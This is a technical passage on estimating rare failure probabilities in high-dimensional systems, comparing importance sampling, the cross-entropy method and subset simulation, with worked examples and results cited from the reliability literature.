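Engineers met this problem when they began to analyse structures with many uncertain parameters. For standard normal inputs, Au and Beck (2002), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, found that proposals centred at design points work if their covariance matrices do not deviate significantly from the identity matrix. A proposal that changes only the variance of x₁ can meet this condition in any dimension, but one that slightly changes the variance of each of a thousand inputs does not. Au and Beck also concluded that proposals built from random pre-samples, such as failing inputs found in an earlier run, generally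 do not work in high dimension. This is because of where normal samples lie.

### Normal samples lie in a thin shell

The squared distance from the origin of a standard normal sample with d inputs is a sum of d squares, each with mean one and variance two, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Most samples therefore lie in a shell around the origin, at a distance near √d with a standard deviation of about 0.71, whatever d is. *SunBURST* (2026) lists the shell's radius as 10.0 for 100 inputs and 31.6 for 1,000, with the same thickness in both cases. Practically no samples fall near the origin, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume.

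The design point is just as untypical. With 1,000 inputs, it lies 4.753 from the origin, while a typical failing input lies about 32 away. The angle between them, measured at the origin, is about 81 degrees, because the failing input's first coordinate is near 4.95 and its other 999 coordinates together contribute much more to its length. For image noise, the design point would be a faint, perfectly structured perturbation, whereas a typical failing input looks like any other noisy image. *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* (Katafygiotis and Zuev, 2008) uses this geometry to explain how well several reliability methods perform, including importance sampling.

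A proposal centred at the design point works well on the linear example because its samples spread out in all the other directions exactly as the input distribution does. They end up about 32 from the origin, where the failing inputs are, rather than near the proposal's centre. Raising σ to 1.1 moves the samples outwards. With 100 inputs, the shell's radius grows from 10 to 11, so the old and new shells still overlap. With 1,000, it grows from 31.6 to 34.8. This increase is more than four times the shell's thickness, so the proposal hardly ever produces an input at a typical distance.

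The same reasoning explains Au and Beck's result on pre-samples. Suppose a user finds one failing input and centres a proposal with unit variances on it. The input's irrelevant coordinates are random, and together they have a length of about √d, so the proposal's sideways error c is also about √d. When d = 1,000, the factor e^(c²) in the second moment is about e¹⁰⁰⁰. Mixing several hundred such proposals helps very little, because the irrelevant part of a new failing input is nearly at right angles to the irrelevant parts of all the earlier ones.

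A curved failure boundary can make even the exact design point a bad centre. As an extreme case, suppose a system with 1,000 inputs fails when its input vector is more than 35.0 from the origin, which again has a probability of about one in a million. Every point on the boundary is then a design point. If the proposal is centred on one of them, nearly all failing inputs lie at right angles to its shift and have weights around exp(35²/2), or 10²⁶⁶, so plain Monte Carlo would be far better. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) attributes to Katafygiotis and Zuev the conclusion that choosing a suitable proposal is practically impossible for strongly nonlinear problems in high dimension. This is a fair warning against relying on the design point, but it goes too far for problems where failure occurs in only a few directions.

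### The relative entropy law

The variance can overstate how many samples a proposal needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) derived a more accurate measure in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They showed that importance sampling needs roughly e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, between the perfect proposal q* and the actual proposal q.

Let r(x) = q*(x)/q(x), which for a failing input is its importance weight divided by p. The proposal q has 1/r(x) times the density of q* at x. If typical failing inputs have r = 1,000, a run of a hundred samples will probably contain none of them, and the estimate will be too low. D is the average of ln r over failing inputs, so e^D is a typical value of r.

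The theorem makes this precise in both directions. With n = e^(D+t) samples, the average of |p̂/p − 1| is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln r > D + t/2),

where the probability refers to a random failing input. With only n = e^(D−t) samples, the chance that the estimate reaches even half of p is at most e^(−t/2) + 2P(ln r ≤ D − t/2). Both bounds are small once t is well above the usual fluctuation of ln r. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make the bounds tight, so they are better for finding the order of magnitude of n than for setting error bars.

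Plain Monte Carlo, whose proposal is the input distribution, provides a simple check on the law. Here r is 1/p for every failing input, so D is ln(1/p) and the law gives 1/p samples. This agrees with the exact formula, 1/(pδ²), apart from the precision factor 1/δ². *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2023) uses the corresponding result for nested events, in which D is ln(P/p) for a proposal restricted to an event of probability P that contains the failure region. For p = 10⁻⁶, splitting breaks ln(10⁶) into six steps of ln 10, so the numbers of samples needed for the steps add instead of multiplying.

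For the proposal with σ = 1.1, each irrelevant input adds ln σ + 1/(2σ²) − 1/2 = 0.0085 to D. The first input contributes 1.6, so with 1,000 irrelevant inputs D is about 10.1 and e^D is about 25,000. But ln r fluctuates by about 4. At 25,000 samples, failing inputs that account for half of p have an r above the sample size, so a run will rarely include them. This share falls to about a sixth at 1.3 million samples and about 2% at 70 million. Importance sampling therefore needs tens of millions of calls, which is far fewer than the 2.8 billion estimated from the variance but still exponential in the number of inputs.

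The variance of the estimate can be infinite even when the relative entropy D is finite. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives the example of a standard normal input and a normal proposal with variance one half. One irrelevant input of this kind adds only 0.15 to D and would do little harm in practice. A thousand would add 153, which multiplies e^D by about 10⁶⁶.

Relative entropy always adds across independent inputs. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) notes that it then grows linearly with dimension, which makes the required sample size grow exponentially. But for problems with normal noise and a fixed number of observations, the same paper's bounds on the error, averaged over possible observations, do not depend on the number of unknowns. This is because the observations carry information about only a few directions, and the target matches the proposal in the rest.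 The same holds in the linear example when the proposal keeps the original distribution of the irrelevant inputs.

### Effective sample size as a warning

Users do not know q* and so cannot compute D. What they usually monitor is the effective sample size, which *Adaptive importance sampling for heavy-tailed distributions via α-divergence minimization* describes as the most widely used measure of performance for importance sampling. Let Wᵢ be the importance weight of sample i if it fails and zero otherwise. Then

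ESS = (Σᵢ Wᵢ)² / Σᵢ Wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of failures if all failing samples have the same weight, and is close to one if one weight is much larger than the others. Putting the sample averages into the error formula for importance sampling gives δ² ≈ 1/ESS − 1/n, so an error δ of 10% requires an ESS of about 100. In plain Monte Carlo, this means about 100 failures.

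Weight degeneracy caused by many small errors usually produces a low effective sample size. A low value reliably indicates a problem but gives little idea of how much larger the sample should be. The effective sample size can't fall below one, so a run of 1,000 samples can never indicate a relative second moment above 1,000, even if the true value is 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A high value is no more reassuring than a narrow error bar, since the run may have missed the largest weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead. This avoids estimating a variance, but it can't detect an input that the proposal never produced.

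### Why fitting the proposal makes it worse

A user who sets the proposal by hand can leave the distribution of the irrelevant inputs unchanged. The cross-entropy method estimates its proposal from a limited sample, without information about which inputs are irrelevant. With d inputs, a normal proposal has d parameters in its mean and d(d + 1)/2 in its covariance matrix, for a total of d(d + 3)/2. That is 65 parameters for ten inputs, 5,150 for a hundred, and about 11 billion for an ImageNet picture. *Optimal projection to improve parametric importance sampling in high dimension* (2021) gives this quadratic growth as a reason adaptive methods can fail.

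In the first round on the linear example with 100 inputs, the method draws 1,000 samples from the input distribution and keeps the best tenth. These 100 elite samples have equal weight because they come from the input distribution. Any 100 points in a 100-dimensional space lie in a hyperplane, so the fitted variance is exactly zero in at least one direction, and the next proposal only generates samples in that hyperplane.

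With 10,000 samples, the elite contains 1,000. The true variance of every irrelevant input is one, but by a standard result on random matrices, the fitted variances in different directions range from about (1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))², where N is the size of the elite. In this case, the range is 0.47 to 1.73. The smallest fitted variance is below one half, so the weights in the next round have infinite variance, even though the elite has ten samples for every input.

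Relative entropy gives a rough estimate of how large the elite should be. When N is large, each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2N) to D, so a full normal proposal adds about d(d + 3)/(4N). Keeping this increase below one takes around 2,600 elite samples for 100 inputs, 250,000 for 1,000, and 5.7 billion for the picture. These figures assume the elite samples are independent and have equal weights. After the first round the weights are unequal, which lowers the effective sample size and makes the next fit noisier.

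### Polynomial growth, with conditions

If N has to grow like d², the method needs many samples in high dimension, but not exponentially many. Beh, Shadmi and Simatos (2023), in *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence into adaptive importance sampling schemes*, proved a result of this kind, contrary to what they call the common belief. They separate the learning sample, which is used to fit the proposal, from the final sample, which is used to estimate p. In the cross-entropy method, if the learning sample grows faster than some fixed power of d, the final sample can grow arbitrarily slowly and the estimate will still converge to p, without any single weight dominating the estimate.

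The theorem requires standard normal inputs, a score that varies continuously, and an elite fraction and a failure probability that stay above fixed positive values as d grows. The last condition holds in the linear example, where p stays at 10⁻⁶ for every d. It also suits engineering models in which d is the number of terms used to approximate a random material property, since adding terms refines the model and p settles at a limit. For simplicity, the proof uses separate samples to set each threshold and to fit the normal distribution, while practical versions use one sample for both.

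The theorem's weak point is its unspecified power of d. From the argument, the exponent appears to be 8 times the larger of 1 and 1/λ − 1, where λ is the smallest variance that the method fits in any direction in any round. In the linear example, the variance of x₁ among failing inputs is 0.036, so the exponent would exceed 200. A bound that large rules out exponential growth in theory but doesn't help in choosing a sample size.

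Beh, Shadmi and Simatos obtained much smaller exponents in a simplified setting where independent samples from q* are available for the fit. A learning sample that grows faster than d² is then enough to fit a full covariance matrix. They also give evidence that d² is the right threshold, which agrees with the parameter count above. If the method fits variances in only r chosen directions and leaves the others at one, a sample that grows faster than rd is enough.

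But the cross-entropy method has to fit its covariance matrix to weighted samples from the previous proposal, and this is harder. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2026), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, isolated this step. They assume that failure depends on a bounded number of linear combinations of the inputs, and that the previous proposal has unit variance in all but a few directions. As before, p must not shrink to zero. For n samples, accuracy depends on

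M = (d/n) × (largest r among the samples).

As the number of inputs d grows, the relative error of the fitted covariance matrix tends to zero if M does, and to infinity if M does. The largest r grows with the sample size n, so n has to grow faster than d for the error to tend to zero.

The required growth in sample size depends on λ₁, the smallest variance of the previous proposal. Growth faster than d^(1/λ₁) always suffices, and in some cases, including a flat failure boundary with the proposal centred at the origin, slower growth fails. In the linear example with an elite of one tenth, the first fit gives x₁ a variance of about 0.17, so this guarantee requires growth of roughly d⁶ for the second fit. Fitting the small variance correctly therefore makes the next fit harder. These growth rates leave out constants, so they do not imply that 100 inputs require 100⁶ samples.

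In the paper's simulations, importance sampling deteriorates at moderate dimensions. One test used the linear example with 100 inputs and a threshold of 5 instead of 4.753, which makes p equal to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Each of the 200 repetitions used 10,000 learning samples per round and a final sample of 2,000. Most repetitions of the ordinary cross-entropy method diverged after the third round. The method also failed to converge on a quadratic score and on a financial portfolio model, both with 334 inputs, failure probabilities of a few in a million and 5,000 learning samples per round. The improved version, which uses a smooth failure indicator, also did poorly.

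Changing only how the method treated the covariance matrix made a large difference. Fitting the variance along the direction of the estimated mean and keeping all others at one gave satisfactory results on the linear and financial problems, though the quadratic one remained difficult. Choosing the direction of smallest fitted variance instead gave very poor results with the ordinary method on all three. Beh, Morio and Simatos put the practical limit of the unmodified method at about ten inputs, which seems low for a large simulation budget but reasonable for the sample sizes engineers usually have.

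### When failures also become rarer

These theorems assume that p stays above a fixed value, so they don't cover rare events, where p tends to zero. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) cover this case in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, giving an exact condition that sharpens the relative entropy law. The estimate converges to p if and only if r/n tends to zero for a random failing input, so the sample size n must grow faster than r for practically all failing inputs, not just faster than r's typical value. For plain Monte Carlo, the condition is that np grows without limit.

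They then apply it to a flat failure boundary that moves further and further from the origin, in any number of dimensions. As p shrinks, D for the best-fitting normal proposal tends to ½ ln(2π/e), or about 0.42. The estimate therefore converges as long as the sample size grows without bound, however slowly, while plain Monte Carlo needs more than 1/p samples. Whether the same is true for other failure regions is an open question.

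This ideal proposal has the correct mean and variances, and the result is sensitive to errors in the mean's direction. If that direction is wrong by an angle θ and all variances are one, D rises by at least m² sin²θ/2, where m is the average of x₁ among failing inputs. In the linear example m is 4.95, so an error of 30 degrees multiplies the required sample size by about 21 and an error of 60 degrees by about 10,000. With many inputs, small errors in each coordinate easily add up to an angle this large.

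The paper also notes that the best-fitting normal has very heavy-tailed weights because its variance across the boundary is so small. It conjectures that once the sample is large enough for plain Monte Carlo to work, plain Monte Carlo may converge faster than importance sampling with this normal. That would matter little at p = 10⁻⁶ with a budget of a few thousand calls, but it is another argument against fitting the variance across the boundary.

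### Does importance sampling scale poorly?

How poorly importance sampling scales with dimension depends on the proposal. With a fixed proposal that differs a little from the input distribution in every input, the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It need not grow at all if the proposal differs in only a few well-chosen directions. For the cross-entropy method with a full covariance matrix, the growth is polynomial in theory, but the exponents are high enough that the method fails at 100 inputs in practice. Importance sampling is still often said to scale poorly with dimension, and Webb and colleagues dismissed the cross-entropy method in favour of splitting for neural networks. Beh, Shadmi and Simatos trace this belief partly to particle filters, a related technique for tracking moving systems, where exponential growth has been proved.

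Fitting only the mean takes far fewer samples. In the linear example, each irrelevant coordinate of the fitted mean is off by about 1/√ESS, where ESS is the effective sample size of the elite, so the total sideways error c satisfies c² ≈ d/ESS. This error inflates the weights in the next round and lowers its effective sample size. Over the four rounds described earlier, about 30d samples per round keep c below one. The 1,000 samples per round that were ample for two inputs would be enough for about 33. The four rounds would take about 120,000 calls for a thousand inputs and about 18 million for an ImageNet picture. Those 18 million calls are still less than a fifth of what plain Monte Carlo requires, but more than 170 times the 104,000 calls of subset simulation, if the subset simulation figure does not also grow with the number of inputs.

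## Does splitting escape the problem of dimension?

Splitting escapes the problem of dimension in its ideal form. If the score varies continuously and the user can draw independent inputs that score above any given level, the squared relative error of worst-particle splitting is p^(−1/N) − 1 for any dimension d. Bréhier builds this independence from d into the set-up, where a function maps a vector of any length to one real number and only the distribution of that number matters.

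Importance sampling deteriorates because the logarithm of its weight is a sum of d fluctuating terms. Splitting has no such sum, because each new level changes the target distribution only by removing the inputs below it. Every survivor therefore has the same weight, 1/pⱼ.

Bréhier writes that the most restrictive assumption is probably perfect sampling above a level. The analysis covers practical versions that use Markov chain moves only in the limit of infinitely many moves. If dimension affects splitting, it does so through those moves.

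### Three moves

Each move must preserve the input distribution conditional on the score being above the current level. The standard method, Metropolis–Hastings, applies two tests to a candidate x′. With symmetric steps, the candidate passes the first test with probability min(1, f(x′)/f(x)), which requires no model call. The second test uses one model call to check that the candidate's score is above the level. Splitting therefore avoids a density ratio in its estimate but still uses one in the first test of each move.

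An ordinary random walk proposes x′ = x + σz, where z is a vector of d fresh standard normal variables. This adds about σ²d to the squared length of x and pushes the candidate out of the thin shell where nearly all samples lie. With 100 inputs and σ = 1, a particle at the typical distance of 10 from the origin passes the density test about once in a million tries. σ therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d. Papaioannou and colleagues cite the classical results that the best acceptance rate for this walk is 0.234 and that each proposal is then worth about 0.331/d of an independent sample. One independent sample therefore takes about 3,000 proposals with 1,000 inputs, and about 455,000 for an ImageNet picture. Roughly a quarter of these proposals pass the density test and need a model call.

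Au and Beck's component-wise move applies the density test to each input separately. It proposes a new value for one input, keeps the old value if the test fails, and goes on to the next. One model call then checks whether the assembled candidate is above the level. With steps of standard deviation one, about 70% of the inputs change at each move, however many there are. The drawbacks are that the other 30% keep their old values and that the inputs must be independent, since otherwise the joint density is not a product of one factor per input. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* points out that the inputs need not be normal.

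The third move is the one that Guyader and colleagues used, rewritten with a different step parameter:

x′ = √(1 − s²) x + s z, with s between 0 and 1.

Engineers call this move conditional sampling, and statisticians call it the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson move. The current point x and the candidate x′ are jointly normal, and swapping them leaves their joint density unchanged. The candidate therefore always passes the density test, for any s and any dimension d, and the chain rejects it only when its score falls below the level. The candidates also stay in the shell.

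*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (Wang, Broccardo and Song, 2017) derives the same formula from mechanics. It treats x as the position of a particle and z as its random initial momentum. If the inputs are standard normal and the path stays above the level, the position after time t is exactly x cos t + z sin t, which is the normal-preserving move with s = sin t.

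### What limits the step

In the linear example, only x₁ affects the score, and its next value depends only on its present value and z₁. The chain therefore accepts and rejects in exactly the same pattern with 150,528 inputs as with one, so the extra inputs don't slow it down. The same is true if the score is a sum of all the inputs, because a rotation turns that sum into a single coordinate and leaves the distribution of z unchanged.

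The level test does limit s. Papaioannou and colleagues found that the chain is most efficient when it accepts about 44% of candidates. At the failure boundary of the linear example, this requires s ≈ 0.30. Particles there are past the boundary by only about 0.2 on average, and longer steps mostly end up back below it.

Curvature alone does little harm to splitting. In the earlier example, where a system fails when its 1,000 inputs are more than 35.0 from the origin, the importance weights were around 10²⁶⁶. With the normal-preserving move, the same problem only reduces s from 0.30 to about 0.22, and adding more inputs at the same p hardly changes it further.

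A redundant system is harder. Suppose it has k components, component i fails when xᵢ > c, and the system fails only if all of them do. Choose c for each k so that p stays at 10⁻⁶. A candidate now has to keep every one of k inputs above c, and the step that gives 44% acceptance shrinks:

| Components | s for 44% acceptance | Accepted moves to halve an input's correlation with its start |
|---|---|---|
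| 1 | 0.30 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 57 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 410 |

The last column does not account for how the level affects accepted moves, and the score may become uncorrelated with its starting value sooner than the individual inputs do. In all these examples, s is 1.5 to 2 times the average distance by which particles are past the boundary. The step is determined by that distance rather than directly by the number of inputs.

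If inputs differ in importance, each can have its own step size. Papaioannou and colleagues tested this on a quadratic score with 100 inputs, two of which had more influence than the rest. One adaptive version set each input's step size from the spread of that input among the surviving particles, so influential inputs moved in small steps and the rest moved almost freely. The more influence the two inputs had, the more this version outperformed one that adapted a single step size for all inputs. When all inputs matter equally, the estimated spreads are mostly noise and can make the method worse.

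### The effect on cost

For a relative error δ, worst-particle splitting takes about T(ln(1/p))²/δ² model calls, where T is the number of moves per replacement. Subset simulation with p₀ = 0.1 takes about 1.5(1 + γ)(ln(1/p))²/δ². Dimension can enter these formulas only through T and γ.

With an ordinary random walk, T grows with the number of inputs. For each replacement to be nearly independent, T must be about 700 calls for 1,000 inputs and about 106,000 for an ImageNet picture, counting only proposals that pass the density test. Estimating p = 10⁻⁶ with 10% error then takes about 13 million and 2 billion calls, respectively. Plain Monte Carlo needs 100 million, so splitting with the random walk loses its advantage at around 7,400 inputs. With the normal-preserving move and T = 20, the linear example takes 383,000 calls at any d.

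For subset simulation, the formula underestimates the effect of bad moves because it treats the chains as independent. Its bound is a tenfold increase in computation. But if no move ever succeeded, the particles that survived six levels would all be copies of about one in a million of the original particles, and the method would be no better than plain Monte Carlo with N samples.

### Measured behaviour as inputs are added

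Papaioannou and colleagues raised the number of inputs while holding p at 10⁻² and then at 10⁻⁴. Their score was the sum of the inputs divided by √d, and they ran each method 500 times with 1,000 particles per level. Above about five inputs, the component-wise and normal-preserving moves had similar coefficients of variation, and the number of calls needed for a given accuracy was about the same at any dimension. The similarity between the moves is unsurprising, because the normal-preserving move used a correlation of 0.8 between x and x′, and component-wise steps of standard deviation one produce a correlation of about 0.77.

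They also tested a shortcut that redraws each candidate until it passes the density test. This avoids repeated particles but only approximately preserves the input distribution. Its estimates were biased, and the bias tended to grow with more inputs and rarer failures.

JuliaUQ's *High dimensional Subset simulation* compares three variants from an open-source package, again on a sum of normal inputs, this time with 200 of them. It uses 2,000 samples per level and 100 runs at each of a series of decreasing failure probabilities p. The spread of the estimates grew as p fell, and it was larger for the Metropolis–Hastings variant than for conditional sampling with a fixed or an adaptive step. Part of this gap may come from tuning, because the Metropolis–Hastings variant drew its steps uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, half the width that Au and Beck suggested. Another test increases the number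 of inputs with p held at 10⁻⁴, and JuliaUQ describes all three variants as efficient in high dimension.

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* reports 100 runs of the component-wise version on a problem with 1,000 inputs, using 3,000 samples per level. The average estimate nearly matched the true probability across the whole range of thresholds. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of samples started to become unreliable for probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

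All these scores are linear, and for a linear score dimension does not affect how well the normal-preserving move performs. The tests therefore confirm that the implementations work but give little evidence about harder cases. The same paper by Papaioannou and colleagues includes a better test, a diffusion equation whose random material property takes 200 inputs to describe, many of them influential. Conditional sampling with an adaptive step did best on this test. The component-wise move with steps of standard deviation one did poorly for small p, which suggests that its steps were too long for the later levels.

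Theory goes somewhat beyond linear scores. *On the mixing properties of some preconditioned multiproposal Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2026) proves convergence rates that do not depend on dimension for versions of the normal-preserving move that draw several candidates at once. It addresses general sampling from distributions defined relative to a normal one, not splitting in particular. For subset simulation itself, *Optimality conditions for MCMC in rare event risk analysis* (2026) derives conditions under which a move minimises the correlation between successive samples, and it lists theoretical and computational questions that remain open.

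### What gradients add

A Langevin move uses the gradient to add a drift towards higher density to the random walk, which lets the chain take longer steps. *On the Stability of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in High Dimensions* (Beskos, Crisan and Jasra, 2011) gives results from the Markov chain literature in which the Langevin chain needs about d^(1/3) moves and the random walk about d. Ignoring constants, that is 10 moves instead of 1,000 for a thousand inputs. The gain matters little for standard normal inputs, because the normal-preserving move already passes every density test without a gradient.

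The case for gradients is stronger when the inputs have a complicated joint distribution that the user cannot easily transform to normal. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then has to compute each candidate's path numerically over many time steps, with a gradient at every step. If the input density is a known formula, these gradients take no model calls. Thaler, Dhulipala and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Analysis of Complex Systems using Subset Simulations with Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, also treat systems whose input distribution must be inferred from data, where each gradient takes a full model evaluation. They train a neural network to predict the gradients, which speeds up the path computation more than twentyfold and leaves one model call per candidate, for the level test. The training data must be generated first, and the predictions can become unreliable in low-probability regions of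 complex high-dimensional distributions, where splitting needs them.

Computing the gradients by finite differences would cancel the gain. If each gradient takes d model calls, d^(1/3) Langevin moves take d^(4/3) calls, more than the random walk they replace.

### How many intermediate steps are enough?

Mathematicians study splitting as a case of sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples through a series of intermediate distributions and reweights it at each step. Beskos and colleagues asked how many steps are needed to keep the weight from concentrating on a few samples as d grows. Their target distribution has d independent, identically distributed inputs, and they reached it by raising its density to a power that increases to one in n equal steps. Between steps, a separate Markov chain move updates each input.

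Each step multiplies a particle's weight by a factor whose logarithm is a sum of d terms, each of size about 1/n. The variance of that sum is proportional to d/n². If the moves refresh the particles well, the n steps contribute almost independently, so the variance of the total log-weight is proportional to d/n. A single step gives a variance proportional to d, which causes the exponential collapse of ordinary importance sampling. With n = d steps, the variance stays bounded as d grows.

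Beskos and colleagues prove that the critical number of steps is d, the number of inputs. With d steps and a fixed population of N particles, the effective sample size settles at a random value between 1 and N as d grows. It tends to N if the number of steps grows faster than d, and to 1 if the number grows more slowly. With d steps, the total work is proportional to Nd², because each step updates d inputs for each of the N particles. This result answered an earlier conjecture that the number of steps would be prohibitive in truly high-dimensional systems.

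The theorem relies on moves that treat each input separately. Beskos and colleagues conjecture that the work rises to Nd³ for a random walk in all inputs at once, and to Nd^(7/3) for Langevin moves. The proof also assumes independent inputs for simplicity, although Beskos and colleagues expect the analysis to be relevant more widely.

Splitting with a fixed p needs far fewer steps, because its target differs from the input distribution by a relative entropy of only ln(1/p), whatever d is. In the theorem, the target differs in every input, so the relative entropy grows in proportion to d. It also grows this way for some failure regions. If a system fails when the average of its squared inputs exceeds two, p is about 10⁻⁸ with 100 inputs and about 10⁻⁶⁸ with 1,000. Splitting then needs about 68 levels instead of 8, and s falls from about 0.2 to 0.07, because adding inputs makes failure rarer.

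### When the error really is free of dimension

Splitting is unaffected by dimension in practice only if γ or T stays bounded as inputs are added. This requires a move that preserves the input distribution without shrinking its steps, such as the component-wise or normal-preserving move. Also, p and the distance by which particles clear each level must not shrink. Both conditions hold when the new inputs are irrelevant, act through a few fixed combinations, or only refine the description of the same random load or material. They fail when each new input adds its own constraint, as in the redundant system.

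The chains must also be able to reach every part of the region above a level. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that chains can become trapped in one part of this region, which can happen even with two inputs. Nobody can check these conditions in advance for a black-box score, but the user can increase T and see whether the average and spread of repeated estimates change. For image classifiers, the number of moves required has to be found by such experiments.

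## What must each method know about the failure region?

Unlike the linear example, a black-box system may have more than one failure region or a score that doesn't rise steadily. The table lists what users must know or supply for each method.

| Requirement | Splitting | Importance sampling, proposal chosen in advance | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded score | Yes | No, pass or fail is enough | Yes |
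| Input density | Up to a constant | In full | In full |
| Gradient of the score | No | Only as an aid to finding the design point | No |
| Design point | No | Yes, or another good centre | No |
| Number of separate failure regions | No, but the population must be large enough to keep each one that matters | Yes | Yes, to choose the number of components |
| Suitable parametric shape | No | Yes | Yes |
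| Move that preserves the input distribution | Yes | No | No |

If the score is the same for every safe input, splitting and the cross-entropy method have no intermediate levels to use, and neither is better than plain Monte Carlo. This can happen by accident with a classifier, whose reported confidence may round to exactly 100% for many images even though their logits differ. The score doesn't have to be continuous, though. In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026), the score was a count of losses in a financial portfolio with 102 inputs, and the improved cross-entropy method estimated a probability of 0.0018 with an error of about 6%.

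Importance sampling needs the full input density, including its constant factor, because the density appears in every weight. If the user's formula is off by a constant factor, so is the estimate. Splitting uses the density only in the ratio f(x′)/f(x) in the Metropolis–Hastings test, where the constant cancels. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) names Bayesian statistics and statistical physics as fields where users typically know the density only up to a constant. For example, an engineer who infers the stiffness of an existing bridge from vibration measurements knows the density of the stiffness only up to a constant. For language models, the input density corresponds to the probability of a text.

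Importance sampling also requires information about where the failures are. Gradients can help find a design point, as can adversarial attacks on image classifiers, but finding one design point doesn't show whether there are others. Helal and Elvira (2025) warn that methods relying on a small set of design points may overlook critical failure modes.

### Two failure regions on opposite sides

Suppose the linear system also fails when x₁ is below −4.753, which doubles p to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A user who knows only the design point at b = 4.753 centres the proposal there and makes 540 model calls. About half of the samples fail, all with x₁ above 4.753, and the estimate is near 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10%. The effective sample size is about 84, which is what the user would expect from a sound estimate.

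The true variance is enormous. Integrating f²/q over both regions gives a second moment of

e^(b²) × (Φ(−2b) + ½).

The first term comes from the right-hand region and equals 6.4 × 10⁻¹², as in the original example. The second comes from the left-hand region and equals about 3.2 × 10⁹. Dividing their sum by p², which is 4 × 10⁻¹², gives a relative variance of about 8 × 10²⁰ per call, compared with 5 × 10⁵ for plain Monte Carlo.

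A sample lands in the left-hand region with probability Φ(−2b), or about 10⁻²¹. At a billion calls per second, the first one would take about 32,000 years on average. Its weight would be around 10¹⁵, so a run of 540 calls that included it would give an estimated failure probability of about a trillion. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare, huge estimates supply the missing half of p when averaged over very many runs.

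Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that this kind of failure can occur even when the proposal follows the standard theoretical recipe, which aims at the most probable way for the event to happen. In their examples, the variance can decrease more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo, increase as the event becomes rarer, or be infinite. The two-sided example shows the second behaviour, since e^(b²)/2 grows with b. In all their examples, the event can happen in more than one way, and their remedy is to give explicit weight to the less probable ways. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*, addressed the same problem with mixtures of proposals.

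If the user knows about the second region, a mixture solves the two-sided problem. When half of the samples come from a normal distribution centred at b and half from one centred at −b, the relative second moment is 6.4 again and 540 calls give a real error of 10%, so covering the second region needs no extra calls.

The size of the variance is a poor guide to how much harm an omission does. With the left-hand boundary moved out to −6, the region beyond it accounts for only 0.1% of p. A proposal centred at b still has a relative variance of about 7 × 10²⁰, but in practice its estimates would be 0.1% too low. The diagnostics look equally healthy in both cases, so the user can't tell from them whether the run has missed 0.1% of p or half of it.

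Whether the cross-entropy method covers both failure regions depends on which parameters it fits. With the score |x₁| − b, the elite samples lie on both sides and their average is near zero. If the method fits only the mean, which was the safer choice on the one-sided problem, the proposal stays near the origin and the threshold stops rising. With a small elite, the proposal may shift to one side by chance and then move toward that region only. If the method also fits the variance, the proposal widens until it covers both regions. In a large sample, the fitted standard deviation is about 4.95, and the final estimate needs about 2,400 calls for a 10% error because two thirds of the samples fall in the safe gap between the regions.

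Choosing a mixture with the right number of components doesn't guarantee success either. Kinnear and DiazDelaO used a mechanical model of two masses joined by springs, whose failure region has two separate parts, one about three times as probable as the other. To raise the dimension without changing p, they replaced each of the two uncertain stiffness variables with a normalised sum of 50 inputs. They ran the improved cross-entropy method 100 times, starting from two components. The average estimate was 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, about a third of the true 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimates varied by only 6% between runs. This suggests that nearly all the runs settled on the less probable part. Because the runs agreed so closely, repeating the procedure, which is the usual precaution, would have increased confidence in the wrong estimate.

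### A score that leads the wrong way

Splitting handles the two-sided example well even if it loses one of the regions. Suppose the population drifts until every particle is on the right. The chance of reaching the next level is the same on both sides, so the estimate remains correct. Losing a region does harm only if that region's share of the population would have changed later.

If the population loses a region that holds a share a of the probability above the current level, and that region holds a share A of the failure probability, the estimate is about

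(1 − A)/(1 − a)

times the true value. In the two-sided example, both shares are one half and the ratio is one. The dangerous case is a region that looks unimportant at an early level and contains most of the failures at the end.

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed several examples of this kind. The best known has two inputs and fails if x₁ exceeds 4 or x₂ exceeds 5. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the first condition accounts for 99% of it. The score is the larger of two functions:

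- s₁ = 0.1x₁ − 0.85 up to x₁ = 3.5, and x₁ − 4 beyond it;
- s₂ = x₂ − 2.3 up to x₂ = 2, and 0.1x₂ − 0.5 beyond it.

Near the origin, the score rises ten times as fast along x₂ as along x₁, so most of the particles with the best scores have a large x₂. Further out the slopes reverse, but by then there may be no particles left in the direction of the main failure region. The next table gives the exact levels for p₀ = 0.1 and the expected number of survivors in the main direction with 500 particles per level, of which 50 survive.

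| Probability of exceeding the level | Level along x₂ | Level along x₁ | Share in the main direction | Expected survivors there, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 49% | 25 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 3.73 | 0.95% | 0.5 |
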